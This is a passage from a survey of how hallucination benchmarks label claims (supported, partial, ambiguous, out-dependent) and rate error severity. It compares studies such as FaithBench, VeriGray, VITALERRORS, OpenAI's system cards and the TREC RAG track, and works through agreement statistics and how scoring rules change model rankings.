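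Krippendorff's alpha, which measures agreement between annotators, was 0.748 for the consistent and unwanted labels, 0.679 when benign counted as consistent, and 0.58 when questionable became a third level. Bao and colleagues took the lower figures as evidence that borderline cases are subjective and need their own labels. The lower agreement could equally be due to definitions that were too loose.

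The choice of which labels to count as errors also changed how the models compared:

| Model | Unwanted only | Adding questionable | Adding benign |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 39% (1st) | 52% (1st) | 66% (joint 2nd) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 49% (4th) | 62% (5th) | 84% (joint 7th) |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 52% (5th) | 59% (4th) | 66% (joint 2nd) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 54% (6th) | 70% (6th) | 80% (6th) |

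Gemini and Llama are less than two points apart on unwanted hallucinations, but more than eleven points apart when questionable ones count too. The "questionable" label doesn't show whether Llama wrote more ambiguous sentences or its summaries were harder to check.

### VeriGray's rules

Ding, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness*, objected that FaithBench's definitions of "questionable" and "benign" were too vague to apply consistently. In one of their examples, a summary said that the golfer Camilo Villegas had tied a record by scoring two holes-in-one. The source passage is confusing, but it does establish that the record was the total of five scored by all players that day, so the summary is wrong. Two of four FaithBench annotators had called the statement questionable and one had called it benign, while Ding and colleagues called it fabricated.

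For their own dataset, VeriGray, they replaced the two grey labels with Out-Dependent and Ambiguous. An annotator asks these questions about each sentence of a summary:

1. Does the sentence state a fact? If not, it is No-Fact.
2. Does the document support it? If so, it is Explicitly-Supported when the document has an equivalent for every event, relation and state in the sentence, and Implicitly-Supported when the reader must infer something.
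3. Does the document contradict it? If so, it is Contradicting.
4. Do the document and outside knowledge together support it? If so, it is Out-Dependent. If not, it is Fabricated.
5. Does the sentence or the document have another plausible reading? If so, repeat the questions for that reading. If the answers lead to different labels, the sentence is Ambiguous.

The definitions can also be written in logical notation. Let D be the document, E outside knowledge and s the sentence. D ⊨ s means D logically implies s, D ⊭ s means it doesn't, and ¬s means s is false.

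| Label | Condition |
|---|---|
| Explicitly- or Implicitly-Supported | D ⊨ s |
| Contradicting | D ⊨ ¬s |
| Out-Dependent | D ⊭ s, but D ∪ E ⊨ s |
| Fabricated | D ⊭ s, D ⊭ ¬s and D ∪ E ⊭ s |

Ambiguous has no formula of its own, because it applies when different readings of the same words meet different conditions.

The example of Out-Dependent comes from an article about the golfer Jack Nicklaus. According to the article, he became the youngest person to wear a green jacket in 1963 and collected a sixth in 1986. A model's summary credited him with six wins at the Masters Tournament. The summary is right, but only a reader who knows that the Masters winner receives a green jacket can tell. With a binary label, a golf fan might mark it supported while someone else marks it unsupported.

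The example of the Ambiguous label is a summary's claim that a chemical plant "was relocated from Xiamen due to pollution concerns and protests in 2007". The document dated the protests to 2007 but gave no date for the move. The claim is Explicitly-Supported if "in 2007" describes the protests, but Fabricated if it describes the move.

These conditions leave some gaps. Ding and colleagues don't count knowledge of the language, such as word meanings, as outside knowledge. Someone could therefore argue that "green jacket" is a golfing term for a Masters win, which would make the Nicklaus sentence Implicitly-Supported. The condition for Out-Dependent also doesn't require the document to contribute anything. A summary sentence saying that the Masters takes place in Georgia would get the same label, although the model would have added a new fact instead of interpreting one from the article.

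The label Ambiguous needs a limit on which readings count as plausible. In one passage, Turkey insisted that a jet had ignored warnings to leave "its airspace", and a summary changed this to Syrian airspace. The FaithBench annotators all called the change unwanted, but Ding and colleagues called the sentence Ambiguous because "its" could be read in different ways. The original label seems better because "its" most naturally means Turkey's.

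### How often the middle labels occur

VeriGray has 412 summaries with 2,044 sentences. The annotators labelled 74% of the sentences as supported and about 15% as unfaithful (Fabricated or Contradicting). They labelled about 9% as Out-Dependent and fewer than 1% as Ambiguous.

For GPT-5, one of the newer models in the study, about 6% of sentences were unfaithful and 16% were Out-Dependent or Ambiguous. Its error rate would be about 6% if the Out-Dependent and Ambiguous sentences were counted as faithful, and 22% if they were counted as errors. These shares may be higher than in ordinary summaries, because Ding and colleagues took their documents from FaithBench, which is weighted toward difficult passages.

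They also tested whether language models could assign the labels. The best system was GPT-5 with a tool for searching web pages that the annotators had collected. Leaving aside the sentences marked Out-Dependent, Ambiguous or No-Fact, it found 72% of the unfaithful sentences, and 75% of those it flagged were unfaithful. All the models missed most of the Out-Dependent and Ambiguous sentences. They usually mistook Out-Dependent sentences for supported ones, perhaps because they used facts from memory without recognising that the document lacked them. Searching the web pages made GPT-5's Out-Dependent labels more accurate but didn't help it find more of these sentences. The result for Ambiguous is only a rough estimate, since at most 20 sentences had that label.

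Two graduate students who specialised in language processing wrote the reference labels. A second annotator reviewed each label, and Ding and colleagues then used five language models to look for mistakes, except in sentences labelled Out-Dependent or Ambiguous. The paper does not report how often the annotators agreed, and its acknowledgements thank a colleague for correcting dozens of annotation errors, so it is unclear whether other people would apply the two middle labels in the same way.

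Ding and colleagues also repeated a problem from FaithBench when they scored the detectors. For one measure, they ranked all the labels by faithfulness and put Ambiguous just above Fabricated. The sentence about the chemical plant doesn't fit in one place in this ranking, because it belongs at the top under one reading and near the bottom under the other.

### Ambiguous items in existing benchmarks

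Datasets with only binary labels also contain ambiguous claims, but the labels don't show which ones. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Seo, Han and colleagues, 2025) searched 1,749 items from 14 benchmarks for such claims.

Four language models first judged every item and explained their verdicts. At least one model disagreed with the benchmark's label on about 40% of the items. Another model then checked whether the explanations for these verdicts were complete, logical and faithful to the document. This left 344 items. Two researchers read each one and decided whether the explanation was correct and whether anything about it was debatable. They sorted the items as follows:

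| Result | Items | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | 159 | The researchers disagreed, or saw a debatable point |
| Mislabelled | 117 | The benchmark's label was wrong |
| Model error | 68 | The benchmark's label was right |

Ambiguous and mislabelled items together made up about 16% of the 1,749. The search could have missed others because it couldn't detect a wrong label that all four models accepted. The figure doesn't apply to the full benchmarks, since Seo and colleagues had already removed many statements that nobody could verify.

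They divided the ambiguous items by their main cause:

| Cause | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Context | 38% | The claim gives a person's full name, but the document doesn't |
| Language | 30% | A company said that a tweet "was a joke, and no offense was meant", and the claim calls this an apology |
| Knowledge | 20% | The document lists a phonetic symbol, and the claim identifies it as the Spanish letter ñ |
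| Numbers | 10% | The document gives 1000.3 and the claim gives 1000 |

These cases need to be resolved in different ways, which labeling them all "ambiguous" would hide. A written margin for rounding would settle the numerical example, while checking the full name may require another source. The dispute over the apology would remain unless the instructions defined what counts as an apology.

Seo and colleagues then compared detectors before and after they removed the ambiguous items and corrected the wrong labels. The scores are the average of the F1 scores for the two verdicts, out of 100:

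| Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 76.0 (1st) | 86.0 (1st) |
| MiniCheck 7B | 73.4 (2nd) | 81.2 (5th) |
| o1 | 72.7 (3rd) | 85.4 (2nd) |
| R1-Qwen 32B | 70.8 (4th) | 82.9 (3rd) |
| R1-Llama 70B | 69.7 (5th) | 81.7 (4th) |

MiniCheck, a small specialised model, fell from second to fifth. Some of that fall may come from the corrected labels, because the study removed items and corrected labels at the same time. The search may also have favoured large general models, since an item could be removed or corrected only if such a model had disagreed with its label. Seo and colleagues excluded the four models used in the search from the ranking, but other large models may make similar judgments.

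The same selection probably explains some very low scores on the ambiguous items alone, where o1 scored 9.4 and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B scored 13.5. Every item in this group had a label that at least one strong model had rejected, so similar models were likely to reject it too. Seo and colleagues suggested instead that the original benchmarks had treated ambiguous cases differently. Agreement between models is better evidence of ambiguity because it doesn't depend on the original labels. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o1 gave the same verdict on 85.3% of the clear items and 69.2% of the ambiguous ones.

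### Written rules for outside knowledge

Some of the doubt over outside knowledge comes from instructions that don't specify which knowledge the annotator may use. In the study by Seo and colleagues, o1 accepted 84% of the items that were ambiguous because of outside knowledge when the prompt asked whether the document strongly implied the claim. It accepted 53% of them when the prompt gave nine worked examples and told it to use only information in the document.

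*The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues, 2026) compares two rules for labelling short answers. Under the faithfulness rule, an answer fails if the reference answer doesn't support everything in it. Under the correctness rule, it fails only if it contradicts the reference or makes a specific false claim. For example, if the reference answer for the year of Marie Curie's first Nobel Prize is "1903", the answer "1903, shared with Pierre Curie and Henri Becquerel" fails the faithfulness rule but passes the correctness rule, because the added detail is true but isn't in the reference.

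They had a person label 900 answers for correctness and gave automatic judges each rule in turn. For GPT-5.4, kappa with the human labels ranged from 0.02 to 0.31 under the faithfulness rule and from 0.62 to 0.78 under the correctness rule, depending on which model had written the answers. Kappa for Claude Opus 4.7 changed much less, from 0.69–0.74 to 0.71–0.76, apparently because it already tended to accept true additions. Stating the rule in the judge's instructions can therefore resolve many of these cases without a middle label, provided that researchers know which rule they want.

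Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, used a rule between these two. Their annotators could look up general terms and concepts, but not specific people, dates or events. One answer called Pete Docter the chief creative officer of Pixar, but the article gave only his surname and not his job. The annotators had to choose Not Mentioned, even though they could easily have confirmed his job online.

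This rule doesn't settle every case either. Annotators are allowed to look up general golfing terms but not facts about a particular tournament, and "green jacket" could be either. Fleiss's kappa was 0.46 on items with three independent votes, although the length of the articles probably also made agreement harder.

### What repeated annotation shows

If annotators disagree because a claim has several valid readings, their votes should follow those readings rather than look like random mistakes. *AMBIFC* (Glockner, Staliūnaitė and colleagues, 2024) tested this with claims based on yes-or-no questions people had typed into a search engine. Annotators compared each claim with a Wikipedia passage and chose supporting, refuting or neutral. If either of the first two annotators chose supporting or refuting, at least three more people labelled the pair.

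One claim was that Gibraltar coins can be used in the United Kingdom. According to the passage, the coins have the same size and weight as British ones and sometimes circulate in Britain. One annotator labelled the passage as supporting the claim, four as neutral and two as refuting it. The verdict depends on whether "can" means that people manage to spend the coins or that the law allows it. With only one annotator, a researcher could have recorded any of the three verdicts without noticing that readers disagree.

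Annotators who chose different verdicts also tended to rely on different sentences. Among pairs with enough votes to compare, alpha for the choice of evidence sentences was 0.264 across all annotators, but 0.565 among those who reached the same verdict. Random mistakes are unlikely to produce this pattern.

Glockner and colleagues also let annotators flag a supporting or refuting verdict as uncertain, or a neutral passage as relevant. They treated either flag as a sign of an unclear case. For pairs with at least five votes, the results were:

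| | No flags | At least one flag |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs | 6,475 | 26,680 |
| Agreement (alpha) | 0.553 | 0.206 |
| Pairs with both supporting and refuting votes | 11.3% | 21.6% |

The flags identify harder cases, but not very precisely. They covered about 89% of the pairs with directly opposed votes, but also 80% of all the pairs in the table. In more than 700 pairs with opposed votes, nobody had flagged anything. Each annotator may have seen only one reading and felt sure of it, so had no reason to use a label for doubt.

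### Whether a label means more than "hard"

A good middle label has conditions that someone can write down and another person can check. A label that means only "hard" may reflect a long document, a careless reading or an unfamiliar subject. The labels in these studies ask annotators to establish different things:

| Label | What the annotator must establish |
|---|---|
| Out-Dependent | The outside fact that completes the support, with a web source |
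| Ambiguous | At least two plausible readings that lead to different verdicts |
| Benign | That outside knowledge or reasoning supports the statement, and that a reader would accept it |
| Questionable | Only that people may disagree |

Out-Dependent comes closest to passing this test, because a reviewer can open the source and check whether it fills the gap. Ambiguous also passes if the annotator writes out the readings, although people may still dispute whether a reading is plausible. Benign passes in part, because a reviewer can check the outside fact but not whether every reader would welcome it. Questionable fails because its definition describes the people judging the statement rather than the statement.

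Annotators should also see the surrounding text before they call a sentence ambiguous. "Curie won another Nobel Prize in 1911" is clear if the previous sentence is about Marie. *ContextCheck* (2026), an automatic judge that reads the preceding sentences, scored more than 10 points higher than the strongest earlier systems on three datasets where that context matters.

Difficulty is worth recording even when nobody can explain it, but this doesn't require the questionable label, because difficulty can be recorded alongside the verdict. Chen and colleagues had annotators choose a verdict and then rate the difficulty of the task separately. The highest rating was for text that remained hard to understand after careful study and seemed to fit several labels. A researcher can use these ratings to find items that need a second opinion while keeping the original verdicts.

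## How serious the error is

A truth label records how much of a claim is right, while a severity label records how much its errors matter to the reader. A mostly correct text can still contain a serious error. Suppose 19 of the 20 atomic claims in a hospital summary are correct, but the other gives a drug dose ten times too high. The summary is 95% right, but a nurse who relied on it could poison the patient.

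Truth and severity can even rank the same two claims in opposite orders. Here are two invented claims from a summary of a patient's records:

| Claim | Error | Details right | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| The patient, a 64-year-old retired teacher with asthma, takes 50 mg of the drug every morning | The dose is 5 mg | 4 of 5 | High |
| The patient came by taxi on Monday with her sister | She came by bus on Tuesday | 1 of 3 | Low |

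The first claim is closer to the truth but much more dangerous. A truth scale with more levels would still rate it as truer than the second.

In the hospital summary from the study by Chung and colleagues, the unsupported mentions of vomiting and cardiomyopathy got the same label. A clinic could add a rule that an error is major if it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment, and minor otherwise. A false record of heart disease would then be major because it could affect which drugs a doctor prescribes, while a false record of vomiting would usually be minor.

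### Errors in the key fact

FActScore counts every atomic claim equally, so an error in the most important one costs no more than an error in an aside. Wanner, Azzopardi and colleagues (2025), in *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others*, measured how much this matters. They took 6,733 questions from six existing datasets. Of these, 3,000 had a single answer, such as who wrote a certain book, and the rest were open requests, such as for a biography. They built their test set, VITALERRORS, in three steps:

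1. GPT-4o answered each question in a paragraph.
2. It removed the one piece of information that mattered most for answering the question, and changed as little else as possible.
3. It went back to the original paragraph and made that piece of information false instead.

One question was which tribe Geronimo belonged to. The falsified answer changed the tribe from Apache to Sioux, but the same sentence still placed him in a band of the Chiricahua Apache. Some falsified answers therefore contradict themselves, although a reader who stops at the first tribe named will get the wrong one.

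The table shows the average share of claims that the sources supported, first for all claims and then for the "vital" ones:

| Claims counted | Type of question | Original | Key fact removed | Key fact falsified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All (FActScore) | Single answer | 82.6% | 82.8% | 76.6% |
| All (FActScore) | Open | 83.6% | 83.6% | 78.8% |
| Vital only | Single answer | 72.8% | 72.2% | 48.7% |
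| Vital only | Open | 82.7% | 82.9% | 75.4% |

Removing the key fact from an answer left its FActScore almost unchanged, because the metric ignores omissions. Making that fact false lowered the score by only five or six points. This is close to the expected drop, since answers to single-answer questions contained 22 atomic claims on average, and one false claim among 22 lowers the score by about 4.5 points, whatever the claim is about.

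Wanner and colleagues had GPT-4o label each claim as vital, okay or less important for answering the question, without considering whether it was true. A typical answer to a single-answer question had only about four vital claims, so one false claim made a much larger difference. Answers to open requests had about 11, and their new score fell by only seven points.

A simpler measure flags an answer if any vital claim is wrong. It flagged 89.5% of the falsified answers to single-answer questions, but also 45.0% of the originals. Some of those originals probably contained serious errors, since GPT-4o had written them without help. Others may have been flagged wrongly, and the published rates don't separate the two cases.

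The test also favours the new measures, because GPT-4o both chose the most important fact to falsify and judged which claims were important. A high detection rate partly shows that GPT-4o's judgements of importance are consistent with each other, and human readers might have chosen differently.

### Importance labels from human annotators

Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, had people assign the importance labels. They collected 1,913 claims from answers that eleven models had given to 85 questions about misleading information on Japanese social media. Three professional annotators gave each claim one label for factuality and a separate one for importance. These are the importance labels, with examples for the question "Is it free to call an ambulance in Japan?":

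| Label | Meaning | Example | Share of claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main | Answers the question, or part of it | Calling an ambulance is generally free | 25% |
| Sub | Gives related information without answering | The hospital may charge for treatment | 65% |
| Irrelevant | Has no direct connection to the question or answer | Japanese fire engines are red | 9% |

A false claim can be as important as a true one. One model's answer contained the claim that calling an ambulance normally costs money, and the annotators labelled this claim both Main and Refuted.

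The annotation cost about $7.50 per claim, because the annotators had to check each one from scratch against web pages. The importance label probably added little to the cost, since they needed to read the question and the full answer anyway.

To check the labels, two more people relabelled 50 of the claims. The original label and both new ones matched on 94% of the claims for factuality and 96% for importance. Three random guesses at importance, made in the proportions shown above, would all match only about 30% of the time. Fifty claims is a small sample, so the true rate for importance could plausibly be as low as 87%. The factuality check was also easier than the original task, because the two people received the passage that had settled each claim and didn't have to search for it.

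Niwa and colleagues did not weight claims by importance, but giving Main claims more weight would barely change the overall error rate of the answers they studied. Among claims that the evidence either supported or refuted, it refuted 22% of both Main and Sub claims. Equal weighting hides serious errors only when errors are concentrated in the important claims. The original answers to single-answer questions in VITALERRORS showed this pattern. Sources supported 72.8% of vital claims, compared with 82.6% of all claims, although an automatic judge produced these figures.

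Importance made more difference to the ranking of automatic judges. Six models labelled the claims for factuality after receiving text from the page that the annotators had used. All six were less accurate on Main claims than on Sub claims, by 3.6 to 12.4 points, and the gap was statistically significant for three of them. These are the accuracies of the four best:

| Judge | All claims | Main | Sub |
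|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 74.6% | 67.0% | 77.0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 74.1% | 70.7% | 74.7% |
| LLM-jp-4 | 74.1% | 71.0% | 74.6% |
| Qwen3-Swallow | 74.1% | 69.7% | 75.4% |

Sonnet 5 ranked first of the four models overall but last on Main claims, where it did significantly worse than GPT-5.1. If the Main and Sub groups counted equally, it would fall to fourth, although less than a point would separate the four models.

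A claim's importance to the question is still only a rough guide to how serious an error in it is. One of the 85 questions was whether drinking baking soda cures cancer. A model might correctly answer no but add that baking soda is safe to drink in any amount. That second claim is a Sub claim because it doesn't answer the question, yet it could do more harm than a small mistake in a Main claim.

### Major and minor errors in OpenAI's system cards

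AI companies have also used severity labels to report on their own models. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety report that accompanied the model, describes a test on prompts typical of real ChatGPT conversations. A language model with web access looked for major and minor factual errors in the answers. OpenAI then reported the share of claims with an error of either kind, and the share of answers with at least one major error. OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, a chart from the card, gives these results:

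| Model | Claims with any error | Answers with a major error | Correct claims per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 |
| gpt-5-main | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 |
| OpenAI o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 |
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 |

The ranking of o3 and GPT-4o depends on the measure. A slightly smaller share of o3's claims than of GPT-4o's contained errors, but more of o3's answers contained a major error. This doesn't prove that o3's errors were worse, because the differences are small and o3 made more claims per answer, which gave it more chances to make a major error.

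The two error rates differ in severity and in whether they count claims or answers, so the gap between them is hard to interpret. When it launched GPT-5.2, OpenAI noted that a far larger share of answers than of claims contains errors, because most answers make many claims. For gpt-5-thinking, the figures imply about one error of any kind for every three answers, while only about one answer in 21 had a major error. Most of its errors were therefore minor, unless the major ones were concentrated in a few answers.

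The card's description of the test gives no rule for telling a major error from a minor one. OpenAI had people check the claims that the automatic grader had extracted, and they agreed with it about whether a claim was correct 75% of the time. Staff who examined the disagreements found that the grader tended to catch real errors that the people had missed. But this check covered only whether claims were correct, so it provides no evidence that people would agree with the grader about which errors were major.

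OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which covers GPT-5.2, still reported both measures in December 2025. By July 2026 OpenAI had changed the test. For OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), it used conversations in which users had flagged a factual error, and measured how often the new model made any error and how often it repeated the flagged one. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), from September, reports the same two measures. Astra made substantially fewer errors than GPT-5.6 Sol, but the results don't show whether its remaining errors were major or minor.

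The repeated-error measure contains some information about severity, because a user cared enough about each flagged error to report it. But people can report only the errors they notice, so the measure may include a wrong film date that annoyed a fan who knew the right one and miss a wrong dose that a patient never noticed.

### Significant issues in answers about the news

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, and the BBC used severity levels in *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). For this study, journalists from 22 public media organisations in 18 countries assessed how ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity answered questions about the news.

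The share of faulty answers depends heavily on how serious a problem must be to count. In their full report, the EBU and BBC found at least one significant issue in 45% of the answers. The share rises to 81% when less serious problems are included, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals. So more than a third of all the answers had only less serious problems. According to an EBU press release (2025), 20% of the answers had major accuracy issues, such as invented details or outdated information.

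All three figures describe the same answers, so people can quote 81% to argue that AI assistants are unreliable or 20% to defend them. The 20% figure covers only accuracy, while the other two also include bad sourcing, such as attributing a claim to a news organisation that never made it.

Sourcing was the most common significant issue, affecting 31% of answers, and it largely explains why Gemini did worst. Gemini had significant issues of some kind in 76% of its answers and significant sourcing issues in 72%. Every other assistant had significant sourcing issues in less than 25% of its answers. These figures are weak evidence of how often Gemini got the news itself wrong.

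### Whether severity depends on the reader

Journalists have good reason to treat bad sourcing as serious, because a false attribution can damage the reputation of the organisation named. Someone who only wants to know whether a law passed may not mind a wrong attribution if the fact is right. The error in the first Curie answer, which confuses chemistry with medicine, also matters more to some readers than to others. It would make a list of chemistry prizewinners wrong, but it hardly matters to a reader who wants to know whether Curie won twice.

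Critics can therefore object that a severity label measures the annotator's idea of the reader more than the error. Wanner and colleagues ran into this problem with biographies, where nobody has established whether a person's birthplace matters more than their occupation. GPT-4o labeled 39% of the claims in answers to open requests as vital, compared with 19% for single-answer questions. Wanner and colleagues left open how much weight each claim should get, because that would depend on what users want and perhaps on the type of question.

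How serious an error is depends on who reads the claim and what they use it for, so researchers can choose a reader and a use before labelling starts. If the reader is a nurse who will use a summary to give a drug, a tenfold overdose in the summary is a major error regardless of the annotator's tastes. Support labels depend on a similar choice, the source that claims are checked against. Min and colleagues chose Wikipedia for FActScore, and few people would call it arbitrary for that reason.

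The 96% match on importance in the study by Niwa and colleagues suggests that people can agree when a written rule ties the label to a question they can all see. Labelling severity is harder because the annotator has to predict what a reader will do with the false information and how much harm will follow, which may take expert knowledge. An annotator without medical training can tell that a claim about a dose answers the question, but may not know whether 50 mg of the drug is dangerous.

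It is harder to establish how answers will be used for a general chatbot than for a hospital tool. A question about a lethal dose may come from a nurse or a novelist. One option is to assume that the reader is whichever likely user has the most to lose. This protects the nurse but will make errors look more serious than they are for most users, so anyone who publishes the resulting rate should also publish the assumption.

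Even if raters agree on every label, the labels can be combined into one score in different ways. Suppose that for every 100 claims, model A makes one major and two minor errors, while model B makes no major errors and 12 minor ones. If a minor error counts as one penalty point and a major error as five, A has 7 points and B has 12. If a major error counts as 20, A has 22 and B still has 12. Because the weight determines which model scores better, publishing the rates of major and minor errors separately is more informative.

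## Do binary labels hide real errors?

The argument that binary labels hide real errors has three premises:

1. Many claims lie between fully supported and unsupported.
2. Annotators with only two verdicts must put these claims on one side, and without a rule they may put similar claims on different sides.
3. The choice of side changes people's conclusions, such as how reliable a model is or which of two models is better.

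Thakur and colleagues provide a good test of this question because their judges labeled thousands of sentences from 45 systems on a three-level scale. Anyone can collapse those labels into binary ones and see what changes.

### How common in-between claims are

Human judges labelled 6,742 sentences from scratch, without seeing GPT-4o's verdicts. GPT-4o labelled the same sentences:

| Label | Human judges | GPT-4o |
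|---|---|---|
| Full Support | 40.8% | 46.1% |
| Partial Support | 24.5% | 35.9% |
| No Support | 34.7% | 18.0% |

GPT-4o and the human judge both used the middle label, Partial Support, often, but they tended to use it for different sentences. At least one of them chose it for nearly half of the sentences, but both chose it for only 12%. When GPT-4o chose it, the human judge also chose it 33% of the time, not much more than the 24.5% expected if their choices were unrelated.

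A partly supported sentence doesn't always contain an error either. Systems could cite up to 20 passages per sentence, but the judges checked only the first one. They rated the sentence about Taylor Swift and John Mayer Partial Support, but another passage in the same study, from New Idea magazine, reports that Swift felt taken advantage of. The fault was in the citation, and the sentence would not have misled a reader who believed it.

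The first premise therefore holds for whole sentences, though 24.5% is not an error rate. The premise is weaker for atomic claims because splitting a sentence resolves many of the mixed cases.

### What the choice of side does to a score

The same labels lead to very different scores when Partial Support counts as a failure (strict), earns half credit, as in the study, or counts as a pass (lenient):

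| Rule | Human judges | GPT-4o | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 40.8% | 46.1% | 5.3 points |
| Half credit | 53.1% | 64.1% | 11.0 points |
| Lenient | 65.3% | 82.0% | 16.7 points |

The human labels give a citation failure rate of 59% under the strict rule, which counts Partial Support as a failure, and 35% under the lenient rule, which counts it as a pass. The rule also affects how generous GPT-4o looks, because it often chose Partial Support where the human judge chose No Support. Both labels are failures under the strict rule, but under the lenient rule GPT-4o passes citations that the human judge failed.

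These figures assume that everyone applies the same rule. Suppose annotators have two verdicts and no instructions about mixed sentences, and each passes half of them at random. Each would report a score of about 53%, the same as with half credit. But two such annotators would disagree on half of the mixed sentences, or about 12% of all sentences, so the average score would look reasonable even though many individual labels were arbitrary. If one annotator passed a fifth of the mixed sentences and another passed four fifths, their scores would be 46% and 60%.

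That example is invented, because nobody in the study judged the same sentences with only two verdicts. Collapsing the labels into two afterwards shows how a stated rule changes a score, but it can't show how consistently people would choose between two verdicts without a rule.

### Whether two levels improve agreement

This table shows how the human and GPT-4o labels combined, as a percentage of all 6,742 sentences:

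| | GPT-4o: full | GPT-4o: partial | GPT-4o: none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human: full | 30.4 | 8.9 | 1.5 |
| Human: partial | 9.8 | 11.9 | 2.8 |
| Human: none | 5.9 | 15.1 | 13.7 |

They disagreed on 44% of the sentences, and in 83% of those cases one of them had chosen Partial Support. Collapsing the labels removes many of these disagreements:

| Labels | Percent agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Three levels | 56% | 0.33 |
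| Strict | 74% | 0.47 |
| Lenient | 75% | 0.37 |

The strict and lenient collapses have almost the same percent agreement but different kappas. After a lenient collapse, passes are so common that the judges would agree on 60% of sentences by chance, compared with 51% after a strict one. After correcting for chance, the judges therefore agreed more consistently on the line between full and partial support than on the line between partial support and none.

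Much of the improvement in agreement comes from ignoring disagreements between neighbouring levels. If these count as half a disagreement, weighted kappa on the three-level scale is 0.43, close to the 0.47 for the strict binary labels. Neither way of merging the three levels into two removes the disagreement on the 7.4% of sentences for which one judge chose full support and the other chose none.

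Higher agreement also has a cost, because the collapsed labels contain less information. One way to measure the loss is to calculate how much one judge's label helps to predict the other's:

Σ p log₂(p / e)

Here p is the share of sentences with a given pair of labels, and e is the share expected if the judges' labels were unrelated. The sum over all pairs is called mutual information, and it is 0 when knowing one judge's label doesn't help predict the other's. For the three-level labels it is 0.24 bits. Collapsing them to two levels lowers it to 0.17 bits under the strict rule and 0.12 under the lenient one. The middle label was therefore noisy but still informative, since removing it discards about 30% to 50% of the information the two judges' labels shared.

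### A third opinion on disputed sentences

Thakur and colleagues had another person relabel 537 sentences on which the human judge and GPT-4o had disagreed. In the from-scratch part of the study, the new judge agreed with GPT-4o on 51% of these sentences and with the first human judge on 31%.

On the disputed sentences, the original human judges chose No Support 47% of the time, GPT-4o chose Partial Support about half the time, and the new judge chose Full Support half the time. If the new judge's rate of Full Support held across all disputed sentences in the from-scratch part, the strict score would rise from 41% to about 52%. Changing the judge would then move the score by 11 or 12 points, compared with 24.5 points for changing from a strict to a lenient collapse.

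This doesn't show that GPT-4o is generally more accurate than people. Only one person relabelled the sentences, and the sample left out every sentence on which the original judges had agreed. Llama 3.1 405B, a second language model, agreed with GPT-4o more closely than the new human judge did. But it also chose Partial Support for about half of the sentences, so the two models may just share a tendency to choose that label.

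Some of the mistakes had nothing to do with the number of levels. For a sentence stating that Swift and Joe Jonas were both 19 when they dated, the human judge chose No Support even though the cited passage gives both ages as 19, probably after reading it too quickly. A binary label would have been just as wrong. GPT-4o made a different kind of mistake when it chose Partial Support for passages that shared only a theme with the sentence. The strict rule corrects such a label by counting it as a failure, while the lenient rule makes the error worse by counting it as support.

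In another part of the study, human judges saw GPT-4o's label before choosing their own. They labelled 4,165 sentences on 14 other topics, and overall agreement rose from 56% to 72%. The increase was largest for the middle label:

| GPT-4o's label | Human chose the same, from scratch | Human chose the same, after seeing it |
|---|---|---|
| Full Support | 66% | 76% |
| Partial Support | 33% | 59% |
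| No Support | 76% | 84% |

The topics differed, so seeing the label may not explain the whole increase. Still, the pattern suggests that people are more easily swayed about partial support than about the two ends of the scale. This supports the second premise, because people who are easily swayed about partly supported sentences are also likely to sort them inconsistently when they have only two verdicts to choose from.

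### When the ranking changes

A change in the overall score matters less if every model's score changes by the same amount. The ranking can change when models differ in how many partly supported claims they make. Suppose two systems each produce 100 sentences:

| | Full | Partial | None | Strict | Half credit | Lenient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 70 | 0 | 30 | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| System B | 50 | 40 | 10 | 50% | 70% | 90% |

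System A scores higher under the strict rule, System B scores higher under the lenient one, and they tie with half credit. Neither binary result is a mistake. System A is better for someone who needs sentences they can use unchanged, while System B is better for someone who wants to avoid sentences with no support at all.

More generally, if f is the share of fully supported sentences, p the share of partly supported ones and w the credit for partial support, a system scores f + wp. Two systems tie when

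w = (f_A − f_B) / (p_B − p_A)

In the example, w is 20/40, or 0.5. A scores higher if the credit is below 0.5, and B scores higher if it is above. If the formula gives a value below 0 or above 1, the same system wins under every rule.

The half-credit score lies midway between the strict and lenient scores, which differ by p, the share of partly supported sentences. Strict or lenient scoring will therefore reverse a half-credit ranking of two systems only if their values of p differ by more than twice the gap between their half-credit scores. In the from-scratch data, the two best systems scored 79.3% and 77.7% with human judges, so a difference in p of just over three points would be enough to reverse their order under one of the two rules. The first and third systems were 7.6 points apart, so reversing their order would require a difference of more than 15 points.

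Rankings can be fairly stable even when individual labels are not. Thakur and colleagues compared how human and GPT-4o scores ranked the systems, using Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. Tau was above 0.79, so at most about one pair of systems in ten was ordered differently. Both sets of scores included half credit, though, so this tests the effect of changing the judge, not of collapsing the labels into two categories.

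*Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) describes a second round with the same three levels and longer questions. The automatic judge was GPT-OSS 120B, an open model. Its overall ranking was again similar to that of the human judges, but it scored nearly every system higher than they did, by widely varying amounts. One system got 74.8% from the human judges and 79.2% from the model, while another got 49.5% and 80.4%. The second system therefore trailed the first by 25 points under the human judges but led it by about one point under the model.

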